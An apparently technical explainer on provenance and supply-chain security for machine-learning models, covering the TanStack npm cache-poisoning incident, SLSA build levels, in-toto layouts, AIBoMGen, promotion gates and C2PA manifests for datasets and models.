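1. The attacker proposed a change to the TanStack repository, and a workflow ran the proposed code with the repository's privileges.
2. That code poisoned a cache of software packages that the release workflow would later restore.
3. During the release, the poisoned code searched the machine's memory for the token that proves the workflow's identity. It used the token to obtain signatures and publish the packages directly.

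The provenance gave the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch. The malicious code then infected more than 170 packages, including some in AI company Mistral's npm namespace. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached the company the same day.

SLSA says npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, although several reports credited the packages with L3. L2 does not require isolation, and the attack violated the L3 rules on caches, secrets and fresh environments. SLSA concludes that an L3 builder would have prevented the cache poisoning, which is true almost by definition because L3 forbids it. However, a particular builder may not enforce the rule, and one of SLSA's own examples is a builder that certifies itself. On GitHub, projects currently reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own,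 so customers must trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

Stricter provenance checks would not have exposed the TanStack packages, because every value matched. The failed release runs were a clue. Both failed after a test step caught a problem, but by then the packages had already been published with the stolen token. SLSA suggests an alert for packages that come from failed runs. Since all 84 versions appeared within six minutes, such an alert would probably have shortened the exposure but not prevented it.

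Two weeks before the attack, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) had compared earlier incidents and listed a cache that silently "crosses trust boundaries" among the recurring weaknesses. A 26 June 2026 update to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* says GitHub has closed the direct route this attack used to write to the cache. The blog warns that release jobs restoring changeable caches can still be exposed.

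### Where training stops resembling a build

Software builds are usually short and easy to repeat, but a large training run can last weeks, and nobody wants to restart it for a small correction. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper from Google, notes that many training libraries therefore let engineers feed new data or code into a running job. This conflicts with L3, which requires the external parameters to be complete, so the builder would have to record every intervention.

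Interruptions also cause difficulty, because a crashed run resumes from the last checkpoint saved by an earlier job, while L3 requires a fresh environment. The builder could treat the checkpoint as a declared input with its own digest. When long jobs share machines, the white paper instead recommends signing every checkpoint so that an attacker cannot substitute a corrupted one. Google's signing library leaves checkpoint signing off by default because signing such large files can delay training.

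For model training, losing reproducibility matters more. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines. With reproducible builds, a clean rebuild of a TanStack package would have differed from the poisoned one. But training rarely gives identical results twice. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over many training steps, so two untampered runs end with different weights and unrelated digests, and a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

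A programmer can review a 20-line change to a training script, but the same script can produce a useful invoice model or a backdoored one, depending on the 50,000 questions and answers in the training data. The white paper says that datasets are often cleaned, copied and extended without a new version number, and that people may be unable to review every change. It also leaves open how much detail to record. The dataset's name takes almost no space, whereas a digest of every example would let an auditor check whether a particular item was in the training data, but would require a larger record and more work. Data that a system writes continuously, such as search logs, has no fixed version to hash.

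SLSA is drafting a dependency track that could help. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, an organisation would record how each third-party dependency entered its systems, and at the highest level a hostile dependency could not falsify its own record. The draft is written for software packages, but it defines a dependency as a file with a digest that a builder can take in, which is broad enough to include purchased datasets and base models.

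### The replies from Google and OpenSSF

Google was optimistic at first, writing in 2023, "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA", though it conceded that descriptions of datasets and pretrained models needed more work. It recommended existing builders such as GitHub Actions for training without GPUs or similar chips, but few language models are trained that way.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* is more cautious. It calls the higher SLSA levels "particularly challenging" for models because training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to sandbox (confine to approved files and connections). For developers outside Google, it proposes "custom reusable trainers", training services that would have the necessary chips and generate provenance without letting the person who starts the job interfere. The invoice company would submit its data and settings and receive weights with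 a record it could not have edited.

The white paper describes several ways to compile the record. The software that loads data and saves models can log what it does, but it will miss files that a job reads in other ways. Storage systems log every file access, but it is hard to match those accesses to models afterwards. The white paper says a sandbox that blocks every file the job has not declared would be ideal, but difficult and costly for training. Google is exploring the storage logs as a supplement for its own models.

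Google's practical advice changed little in the meantime. In January 2025, *The New Frontier of Security* (Google, 2025) again suggested GitHub Actions for smaller models, a month after an attacker had used that service to build the malicious Ultralytics releases. For larger models, it recommended a cloud platform, with a signature and provenance for each release. By October, *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) advised Google Cloud's customers not to apply risk models from ordinary software unchanged, because of the role of data and the opacity of machine-learning models.

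Marcela Melara of Intel presented a verifiable record of a model's whole lineage, which relies on trusted hardware for its integrity, in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a September 2025 talk from SLSA's host, OpenSSF. The talk listed this as an "emerging effort". Melara also co-authored SLSA's build-environment track, which applies the same idea to the builder's own machines.

### The draft build-environment track

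Under the build track, verifiers are expected to trust the builder's machines. SLSA's *Build Environment track* would let them check part of this for themselves. It is a working draft outside version 1.2, and SLSA warns that it may change or disappear. Like the build track, it starts with an L0 that requires nothing.

| Level | What happens before a job starts | Added protection against |
|---|---|---|
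| L1 | The builder verifies signed provenance for the build image, the template for the job's machine | Tampering with the image on its way to the builder |
| L2 | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, measures the environment as it boots | An intruder with the builder's administrator credentials |
| L3 | Hardware also measures the host beneath the environment and signs the result | A compromised hypervisor or cloud administrator account |

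"Measure" here means to compute a digest. At L2, the image's producer publishes signed digests for the boot program, the operating system's kernel, the file system, and the build agent, which receives and runs jobs. When a machine starts, the agent obtains a quote with the actual digests, and the builder compares the two sets. Once the builder assigns a job, the agent signs an attestation that ties the quote to the job's identifier, so an auditor can later find out what environment a training run started in. L3 adds a hardware quote and, according to the draft, requires a confidential VM in practice.

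A correct quote would not have revealed the poisoned cache at TanStack, because the malicious files arrived after the machine had started. The track assumes that software in the image, or installed later, is trustworthy. Protection against cache poisoning comes from Build L3, which the track requires builders at its L2 and above to meet as well.

Even at L3, verifiers must trust the part of the builder that assigns jobs and checks quotes. The draft excludes physical attacks and side channels. It is also inconsistent about how long the evidence lasts: one passage guarantees "continuous integrity" for the environment's whole lifetime, but the definition of L3 covers the state before the build, and the draft leaves hardware-attested checks during a build to a possible L4. Memory encryption can keep the host out throughout the job, but a quote from the start cannot show what software the job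 loaded afterwards. This gap matters much more for a three-week training run than for a ten-minute build.

The draft's list of components that an image producer must measure omits GPUs. Its section on builds that run across several machines contains only the word "TODO", so the draft has no rules yet for the clusters that train large models.

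## in-toto statements for each training step, as used in AIBoMGen

SLSA provenance describes the job that produced the weights, but the invoice model also depends on earlier steps, such as the script that removes duplicates and names. If someone skips that script, the builder can still issue accurate provenance for a model trained on the raw data. in-toto can catch the omission by checking attestations, which record what happened at each step, against a layout that the pipeline's owner signs beforehand. The layout specifies which steps must happen, in what order, who may perform them, and which steps use the outputs of others.

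### An attestation for the cleaning step

An in-toto attestation consists of a statement inside a signed DSSE envelope, the container that OMS also uses. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's four fields. The `_type` field gives the format's version, `subject` lists the artifacts that the claim is about, with their digests, `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the claim itself. The link predicate is simpler than SLSA provenance and records a single step's command, inputs (called materials) and outputs (called products). According to Xygeni's *Attestation format*, the products are the statement's subject in the current link format.

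The invoice company's attestation for the cleaning step could look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "clean.jsonl", "digest": {"sha256": "C"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "in-toto link, version 0.3",
  "predicate": {
    "name": "clean",
    "command": ["python", "clean.py"],
    "materials": [
      {"name": "raw.jsonl", "digest": {"sha256": "E"}},
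      {"name": "clean.py", "digest": {"sha256": "F"}}
    ],
    "byproducts": {"return-value": 0}
  }
}
```

C is the digest of the cleaned dataset, as before, while E and F are the digests of the raw data and the cleaning script. In a real attestation, the two type fields contain web addresses.

Verifiers match subjects by digest alone, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match. If a statement lists digests from several hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough. This is risky if one of the functions is MD5, because it is possible to build two different files with the same MD5 digest, so the verifier has to decide in advance which functions to accept.

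### A layout that catches a skipped step

The layout below covers three steps. It is written in YAML and omits the keys. Each key belongs to a functionary, in-toto's word for a person or machine allowed to perform a step.

```yaml
expires: 2027-04-01
steps:
  - name: deliver
    pubkeys: supplier
    expected_products:
      - CREATE raw.jsonl
      - DISALLOW *
  - name: clean
    pubkeys: engineer
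    expected_command: python clean.py
    expected_materials:
      - MATCH raw.jsonl WITH PRODUCTS FROM deliver
      - ALLOW clean.py
      - DISALLOW *
    expected_products:
      - CREATE clean.jsonl
      - DISALLOW *
  - name: train
    pubkeys: training-service
    expected_materials:
      - MATCH clean.jsonl WITH PRODUCTS FROM clean
      - ALLOW train.py
      - ALLOW base.safetensors
      - DISALLOW *
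    expected_products:
      - CREATE invoice.safetensors
      - DISALLOW *
inspections:
  - name: compare
    run: ls
    expected_materials:
      - MATCH invoice.safetensors WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
```

The rules apply from top to bottom, like firewall rules. A file that no rule covers is allowed by default, so in-toto advises owners to end each list with `DISALLOW *`. An inspection is a command that runs on the customer's machine. Here it only lists the downloaded files, so that the customer's software can compare the weights with those produced by training.

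Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, describe how the customer's software verifies the model:

1. It checks the owner's signature on the layout and the expiry date. The customer needs the owner's public key from a trusted source.
2. For each step, it discards attestations without a valid signature from an authorized functionary. If too few remain, verification fails.
3. It applies the rules, comparing the digests of each step's materials with the products of the step before.
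4. It runs the inspections and applies their rules too.

Suppose an engineer renames the raw data `clean.jsonl` and starts training. Verification stops at step 2 with the error "Link metadata is missing!" because there is no attestation for cleaning. If the engineer supplies last month's cleaning attestation, the `MATCH` rule fails at step 3, because that attestation lists digest C, while the training service recorded digest E for the renamed raw data.

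A dishonest engineer could still sign a false attestation that the cleaning script ran and produced a file with digest E. The owner can make this harder by setting a threshold that requires two functionaries to perform the step and report the same digests. That works for a cleaning script, which gives the same output every time, but rarely for training on GPUs.

Another weakness of the layout is that an `ALLOW` rule checks only a file's name, so a doctored `train.py` or a swapped base model would pass. To prevent this, the company could add a step in which a reviewer signs the digests of both scripts and the base weights, and replace the `ALLOW` rules with `MATCH` rules. In-toto's *Layout Creation Example* notes that a different command generally causes only a warning, so the expected command gives little protection. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* also makes clear that in-toto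 does not prescribe how to carry out a step securely.

Someone who steals the engineer's key can forge only the cleaning step, but someone who steals the owner's key can write a new layout and so control the whole pipeline. Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three deployments of in-toto with 30 past attacks on software suppliers and concluded that it could have addressed 83% to 100% of them. This was their own assessment of known attacks, and they did not test in-toto against live attackers.

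The established tools check layouts against an older link format, which contains the same information without the outer statement. A newer verifier also accepts other predicates, such as test results, but the in-toto project calls it a prototype and warns against using it in production.

### Tekton Chains, which signs whatever ran

Tekton runs pipelines on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Its add-on, Chains, produces attestations automatically. According to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*, Chains monitors every run on the cluster. When a run finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of it, converts the snapshot to a standard format such as SLSA provenance, signs it and stores it.

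*Demo 3*, a tutorial on distributing models through container registries (stores for packaged software), applies this to training. A short Python script loads a dataset, trains a model, computes its accuracy and uploads the model, and Chains does the signing. The tutorial's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms (2024) reproduces, are mainly a few installation commands and a registry password. The result is one signature and two attestations, one for the training task and one for the whole pipeline. The pipeline attestation identifies the exact dataset.

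According to the instructions, the command that downloads an attestation does not verify it, so production systems should use a different command. For simplicity, the demonstration also signs with a long-lived key and does not use a transparency log. It reports no timings.

Chains takes little effort because it accepts any script the user supplies. If the script fetches extra training data from the internet, the attestation can omit that data.

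### Bills of materials written after the fact

A bill of materials lists the components of software so that users can check whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects them. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardizes version 1.7 of CycloneDX. For SPDX, *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator that collects information from Hugging Face, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

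A bill of materials has a different purpose from an in-toto link. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a bill can name the model used but does not record the process behind a change or whether a person reviewed the change.

Most public models also come with little information to put in a bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a bill generator from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.70. Only 39.35% named a dataset, and 25.40% gave any training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

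The fields for training information and intended use were empty in every bill. This is probably partly due to a flaw in the generator, since it seems unlikely that none of 97,940 publishers described what their model was for. But even a perfect generator could only copy what the publisher had written. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes one tool, kBs-aibom, that at least marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved.

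### AIBoMGen, which writes the bill during training

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that monitors the run and generates the AI bill of materials itself. They intend the platform to act as a neutral third party, perhaps backed by a consumer protection agency, so that nobody has to rely on the producer's own claims.

1. The engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform accepts no scripts and offers no command line.
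2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which runs it in a container, an isolated environment for one program. The container has no administrator rights and a read-only file system.
3. The worker trains the model and records the settings, the container image and the computing resources used.
4. It hashes the dataset, the starting model, the trained model, the metrics and the logs with SHA-256, and signs an in-toto link with the digests.
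5. It writes a CycloneDX bill that refers to the link, signs the bill, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can change.

The bill also summarizes the results of regular vulnerability scans of the container images. It does not yet include digests of the worker's own code, which Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding.

Verifiers can ask the platform to check the bill and its link, the link alone, or either one file or all stored files against the link. To check all stored files, the platform downloads them and hashes them again, which would expose tampering in storage. A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the platform's answer can check the signatures with the platform's public key. The platform signs for all users with a single key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a bill for any model.

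According to the abstract, AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". The evaluation supports this by describing types of attack and the defences against them, but it doesn't report how many attacks were tried and caught. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would go unnoticed, and that an attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the training.

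### What the bill costs in time

The tests ran on a single computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor, 32 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 GPU. Vandendriessche and colleagues varied the number of epochs, or passes over the data, and timed the training and the generation of the bill separately. The last column shows the generation time divided by the training time.

| Epochs | Training | Generating the bill | Overhead |
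|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 3.0% |
| 10 | 23.9 s | 0.35 s | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.7 s | 0.38 s | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

The baseline is training on the same platform, so the figures leave out whatever time the containers, the scheduler and the file transfers add.

The nearly constant time for the bill is also unsurprising, because extra epochs don't make the files larger. Larger datasets or models would take longer to hash, but Vandendriessche and colleagues report no times for them.

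The AIBoMGen storage tests used files of different sizes. The bill of materials grew slightly with the dataset but remained small compared with both the dataset and the model.

### Why users cannot bring their own code

AIBoMGen offers only workflows that its operators have approved, which are currently TensorFlow programs for classification and regression on tables and images. The invoice company could not use the platform because it wants to fine-tune a language model. Anyone who uses PyTorch or a new training method would have to wait for the operators to vet and add a workflow that supports it.

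AIBoMGen has this restriction because a user's script would run in the same worker that hashes the files and signs the record. A malicious script could falsify the bill of materials or swap a file before the worker hashed it. SLSA L3 addresses this by denying the job access to the signing key, whereas AIBoMGen doesn't let the job run user code. Google's proposal for "custom reusable trainers" follows similar reasoning.

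Even without scripts, a model file for Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, can contain a "Lambda layer" that runs arbitrary code when someone loads the model. AIBoMGen uses Keras's safe loading mode, but Vandendriessche and colleagues say someone still needs to confirm that this mode blocks all such code.

AIBoMGen restricts the code users can run instead of relying on trusted hardware, which it describes as costly and vulnerable to side channels. It suggests adding a TEE later so that users can run more of their own code. Atlas already uses hardware quotes as evidence for a step.

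The bill covers only training. The invoice company would clean its data before uploading them, so AIBoMGen would not detect it if the engineer had skipped that step. The platform also cannot yet link one model's bill to another's, although the company could list the link as a step in a larger layout of its own.

### A gate that can refuse

Attestations protect users only if somebody checks them and can refuse the artifact. Installation tools did not do this in the Ultralytics attack. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a checkpoint that an artifact must pass before it enters an environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and in-toto attestations, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records why.

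For example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub for fine-tuning, and the model's file format can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. The team can also load the model in a sandbox. If the model tries to contact the internet or start unexpected programs, the gate can block it.

Most public models lack signed provenance, so blocking them all would stop work. Quarantine keeps the design usable, but someone has to review the quarantined models. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this workload, the gate's speed and the attacks it stops, but have not yet done so. Their proposed coverage score counts a step of an attack as covered if it triggers at least one policy, even if the gate then lets the artifact through.

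Working gates already exist for ordinary software. SLSA (2025) describes a sample project, Fritoto, whose release workflow verifies the attestations for its source code before running any other step. SLSA (2025) also demonstrates a policy that checks attestations from several stages together. The verifier then issues a signed summary that users can check.

### When old evidence is still good

If the invoice company fixes a typo in its documentation, it has no reason to repeat the evaluation. If it changes the code that scores the answers, the old score no longer describes the current test. A gate needs a way to distinguish the two cases. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out conditions for accepting an old result:

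- an executor authorized for that check signed it;
- the definition of the check has not changed;
- the intended use and risk level are the same;
- every declared dependency has the same digest as before;
- the result has not expired, and it was a pass.

A prototype gate with these rules stopped eight of nine attempted manipulations, which included editing a failed result and presenting a result from another deployment. A gate that checked signatures, but not who had signed or which files the signatures covered, stopped three, and a gate that trusted the scheduling software stopped one. All three gates missed a change to the definition of the groups in a fairness test, because nobody had declared that definition as a dependency.

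To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the history of 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC). DVC reruns a stage only if its definition, a declared dependency or a declared setting has changed. For each of 38,083 commits, or saved changes, they compared the stages DVC would rerun with those whose code or configuration had actually changed. In the table, a stale result is one that DVC would reuse even though something it depends on had changed.

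| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs avoided | Commits with a stale result | Same, counting changes to software libraries and the like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only (DVC) | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also the code that each stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also files that define the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared dependencies, but everything after an undeclared change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

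Stale results appeared in 31% of the pipelines. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of these, the change had plausibly altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. Evaluation stages had the highest rate of stale results among those reused, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training.

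One of the affected pipelines estimates home values for the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois. In January 2024, a developer corrected one line in the script that computes statistics on how fair the assessments are. Nobody had declared the script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers declared their scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

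The percentages may not apply to companies, because many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments. They are also lower bounds, since the analysis cannot detect every file a program opens. There is little direct confirmation of them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 stages, but only three ran completely and consistently, and one of those gave a different result.

A company can also rerun a random sample of the stages it would otherwise skip. If it reruns a share *ρ* of them, an undeclared dependency that matters in *n* releases goes undetected with probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With a 10% sample and five releases, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the replay, sampling 10% and declaring each dependency found this way removed at most 22% of the commits with stale results, while declaring all imported code from the start removed 87%.

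On an Apple laptop, the gate took about 42 microseconds to check each record. Planning the reruns, signing new records and checking the candidate took 44.3 milliseconds or less in 95% of commits, mostly for hashing folders, and 5.2 seconds in the slowest case. There is no overhead figure for the replay because public repositories rarely show how long their stages take. For the same reason, the 83.4% is a share of stage runs, not hours. In the invoice pipeline, skipping one fine-tuning run would save far more time than skipping ten runs of the cleaning script.

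Faster checking would not help with undeclared dependencies. In a second replay, the prototype gate approved all 1,237 commits that contained stale results. An in-toto layout has the same limitation, because `DISALLOW *` can reject only files that appear in the attestation. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend filling in the dependency list automatically from the imported code and from logs of the files each job read.

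## C2PA manifests for datasets and models

An in-toto layout suits a pipeline when one owner can plan it and knows the participants' keys. The invoice company had no say in how someone else trained its base model or how the data supplier collected the questions. C2PA requires no shared plan. Each organisation signs a manifest for the file it passes on, and the next organisation can include that manifest in its own.

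### From the file to the signature

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard's main specification, builds a manifest from three parts:

- Assertions are labelled statements about the asset, such as the camera's make, an edit or a thumbnail.
- The claim lists the assertions, each with its digest.
- The claim signature covers the claim and comes with a certificate that identifies the signer.

One of the assertions must be a hard binding, which holds a digest of the asset. If someone changes a pixel, the photograph no longer matches the hard binding. If they update the hard binding to match, it no longer matches its digest in the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature.

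In C2PA, an ingredient is a source file used to make a new asset. The new asset's manifest has an ingredient assertion for each source, and if a source has its own manifest, the software normally copies that manifest into the new asset's manifest store. A magazine cover made from two signed photographs therefore carries three manifests, each with its own signature.

Later signers may remove some assertions from an ingredient's manifest, for example to hide a photographer's location. They must record the removal, and they may not remove the hard binding or the list of edits, but they may remove ingredient assertions. A company could therefore remove the base model's training data from the history, and customers would see only that an ingredient used to be there.

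### How datasets and models came in

C2PA was first adopted in photography and journalism, and Spoczynski and colleagues attribute its appeal for machine learning to its extensible metadata format. A hard binding works the same way for model weights as for image data. In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane proposed using authentication and provenance against poisoning attacks, and C2PA cites their paper in its AI guidance. Version 1.3 of the main specification, from April 2023, added assertions for an asset's type and address. Version 1.4, from November 2023, let one manifest cover many files, and the specification's example is a folder of training data.

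The 2.2 edition of the AI guidance recommends putting the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file, because datasets are usually text or binary files with no place to embed one. An asset reference assertion gives the address of the dataset or model. With a sidecar, the digest can also cover the whole dataset or model file. When a manifest is embedded in a photograph, the digest has to skip the bytes that the manifest occupies, and signers may exclude other parts too. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking its signature, because the phone had excluded the location from the digest.

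However, a sidecar is easy to lose, and a hub could replace it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes similar attacks on media, in which attackers strip manifests and reattach them with altered assertions. Version 2.3 of the main specification defines a way to embed a manifest in plain text as invisible Unicode characters. That would be a poor choice for the invoice company's questions and answers, since the model would train on those characters unless someone removed them first.

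For a dataset of many files, the signer can list every file's address and digest in one assertion, much as OMS does, or treat each file as an ingredient with its own manifest. C2PA suggests separate lists for the training, test and evaluation data so that others can check whether the producer cherry-picked the data. If each question were a separate file, an auditor could also compare the lists to find test questions that had leaked into the training data, though this would catch only exact copies.

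An asset type assertion names the machine-learning framework and its version. C2PA's examples use OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, and contain mistakes. One labels a digest as SHA-1, which the main specification does not allow for new manifests. In another pair, the formats of the file describing the network's layers and the file holding its weights appear to be swapped.

The data-mining assertion states whether others may use an asset to train models. Its possible values are allowed, constrained and not allowed. The data supplier could use it to state that only one customer may train on the questions, and the invoice company could use it to forbid competitors from copying its model by training on the model's answers. The assertion does not enforce these restrictions.

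### Fine-tuned models and their releases

C2PA represents a fine-tuned model as an asset with two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A LoRA adapter, a small add-on trained while the base model's weights stay fixed, has the same two ingredients. The adapter cannot run without its base model, but the manifest for the text or images they produce can name the adapter alone. Readers then have to know that a base model was involved. Naming both as an ensemble is clearer but lists the base model twice, since it is already an ingredient of the adapter. C2PA does not yet specify how to represent ensembles.

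For models with several releases, C2PA recommends a manifest for every checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. This lets users trace two releases back to the checkpoint they share. The chain would also document training restarts, which fit badly with SLSA L3's fresh environments. A manifest for the final model alone is enough if the producer has no intermediate checkpoints or won't base a release on them.

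C2PA added the advice on fine-tuning and releases after the 1.4 edition of its guidance. The main specification has also changed, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists 2.4 as the current version.

| Subject | Version 1.4 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, adapters, releases | No guidance | Covered in the 2.2 AI guidance |
| Data-mining assertion | Part of the main specification | Removed in 2.0; another group maintains it |
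| Assertions in the claim | One list | Two lists, "created" and "gathered", since 2.0 |
| Trusted signers | Each validator's own list | Also a C2PA list for hardware and software, since 2.0 |
| Ingredients' manifests | Validation not required | Validation required since 2.1 |
| Plain text files | External manifest | Embedding possible since 2.3 |

The Creator Assertions Working Group took over the data-mining assertion, and its *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) describes the assertion as information from a human actor. This fits with version 2.0, which moved people and organisations out of the core standard and made hardware and software the signers.

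The claim's separate lists of created and gathered assertions follow from the same change. The signer vouches only for the created assertions, which come from the signing software. Information typed in by a person belongs in the gathered list. If an employee of the invoice company enters that the supplier had the right to sell the data, the signature protects that entry from later changes, but the signer does not vouch for it. A regulator would need to check which list an assertion is in.

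### A manifest for the invoice model

The manifest below is for the company's fine-tuned weights. It is in YAML with some names simplified, but real manifests use a binary format. A, B, C and D are the digests from the opening example, and h1 to h8 are the digests of the assertions.

```yaml
claim:
  claim_generator_info: {name: Invoice Trainer, version: "1.0"}
  instanceID: invoice-model-1
  alg: sha256
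  created_assertions:
    - {url: c2pa.hash.data, hash: h1}
    - {url: asset-type, hash: h2}
    - {url: asset-reference, hash: h3}
    - {url: c2pa.actions.v2, hash: h4}
    - {url: c2pa.ingredient.v3, hash: h5}
    - {url: c2pa.ingredient.v3__1, hash: h6}
    - {url: c2pa.ingredient.v3__2, hash: h7}
  gathered_assertions:
    - {url: data-mining, hash: h8}
  signature: c2pa.signature

assertions:
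  c2pa.hash.data: {hash: A}
  asset-type: PyTorch model
  asset-reference: address of invoice.safetensors
  c2pa.actions.v2: [c2pa.opened, com.example.fine-tuned]
  c2pa.ingredient.v3:
    title: base.safetensors
    relationship: parentOf
    data: {hash: D}
    activeManifest: manifest of the base model
  c2pa.ingredient.v3__1:
    title: clean.jsonl
    relationship: componentOf
    data: {hash: C}
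    activeManifest: manifest of the cleaned dataset
  c2pa.ingredient.v3__2:
    title: train.py
    relationship: inputTo
    data: {hash: B}
  data-mining: not allowed
```

If the hub changes the dataset named in the second ingredient, the assertion no longer matches h6. The cleaned dataset's own manifest would list the raw data, with digest E, and include the supplier's manifest if there was one.

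Some of this is the company's own choice. The AI guidance requires only the base model and the dataset as ingredients, so the company added the training script itself. The guidance also doesn't specify which relationship to use for a base model. `parentOf` treats the new weights as an edited version of the old ones, while the guidance's example for training data uses `componentOf`. Settings such as the learning rate have no standard field, so the company would have to invent an assertion for them, and customers' software would need added support to read it.

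C2PA defines two good results for a customer who checks the manifest. "Valid" means that nobody has altered the asset or the manifest, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. C2PA's conformance programme had passed 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. The invoice company's training software would probably be rated only "valid", so customers would have to add its certificate to their own list.

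### Hardware evidence inside the manifest

C2PA has a separate specification, *Attestation in the C2PA Framework*, for adding hardware evidence to a manifest. One of its two motivating examples is a model trained or run in an isolated environment.

The specification offers two methods. In implicit attestation, a service checks the hardware and software once and then certifies a signing key that only the approved software can use. After that, signing works as usual, but a signature reflects the state of the machine when the service issued the certificate. Explicit attestation puts a fresh hardware quote in each manifest. The difficulty is that the quote should cover the claim, while the claim has to list the quote. C2PA resolves it in four steps:

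1. The software drafts the claim without the quote. C2PA calls this the partial claim.
2. It puts the partial claim's digest into a small record, along with the public key that will sign the finished claim. The public key is optional.
3. It obtains a quote over the record's digest.
4. It adds the quote to the manifest as an assertion, lists it in the claim, and signs the claim.

The verifier removes the quote from the list, recomputes the partial claim's digest and compares it with the record. Replacing the quote breaks the claim signature, and if the record includes the public key, nobody can replace the signature alone either. An attacker can still remove both the quote and the signature and start again. Software that can't interpret the quote ignores it.

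The appendix is less precise. It says that quotes, including those from a TPM (a security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts), should cover the partial claim's digest. Read literally, this would leave out the record and the public key, so the quotes would no longer protect against a replaced signature.

The specification remains in current versions mostly as a reference. It was still one of two C2PA technical specifications when version 2.0 was current, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024), and the 2.2 AI guidance still refers model providers to it. However, its instructions were written for version 1.3 and tell the software to add the quote to the claim's `assertions` list. Version 2.0 split that list in two, and new claims must not use the old format. Two developers who updated the instructions differently could compute different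 partial claims and reject each other's quotes, even though the update looks simple.

The appendix defines formats for Android, Intel SGX, TPM 2.0 and Arm devices. SGX protects a single program. The appendix has no format for Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or GPUs, which a company would use for confidential fine-tuning. The company could define its own format, but only verifiers who knew that format could check the attestation quote.

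### Ingredients and in-toto steps

For the fine-tuning step, a C2PA manifest and an in-toto link largely duplicate each other. The manifest's ingredients correspond to the link's materials, the manifest's hard binding holds the same digest as the link's product, and both records are signed. A company that keeps both should generate them from the same run, because otherwise they may conflict, and neither standard specifies which one takes precedence.

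C2PA manifests and in-toto layouts differ in how they treat missing information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". If the engineer skips the cleaning script and trains on the raw data, a manifest that names digest E as the dataset is valid. Under an in-toto layout, the missing step is an error. A layout can also require two people for one step, or a review that leaves no trace in the model. C2PA's ingredient graph contains only assets, so an evaluation appears in it only if somebody adds the report.

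C2PA can also express things that in-toto's links and layouts have no fields for. A manifest can distinguish a parent from a component, state what others may do with the file, and let a signer withhold part of the history while showing that something is missing. The history can also continue after the model's release, since an output's manifest can name the model and the prompt as ingredients. A customer could then trace a generated document back to the dataset.

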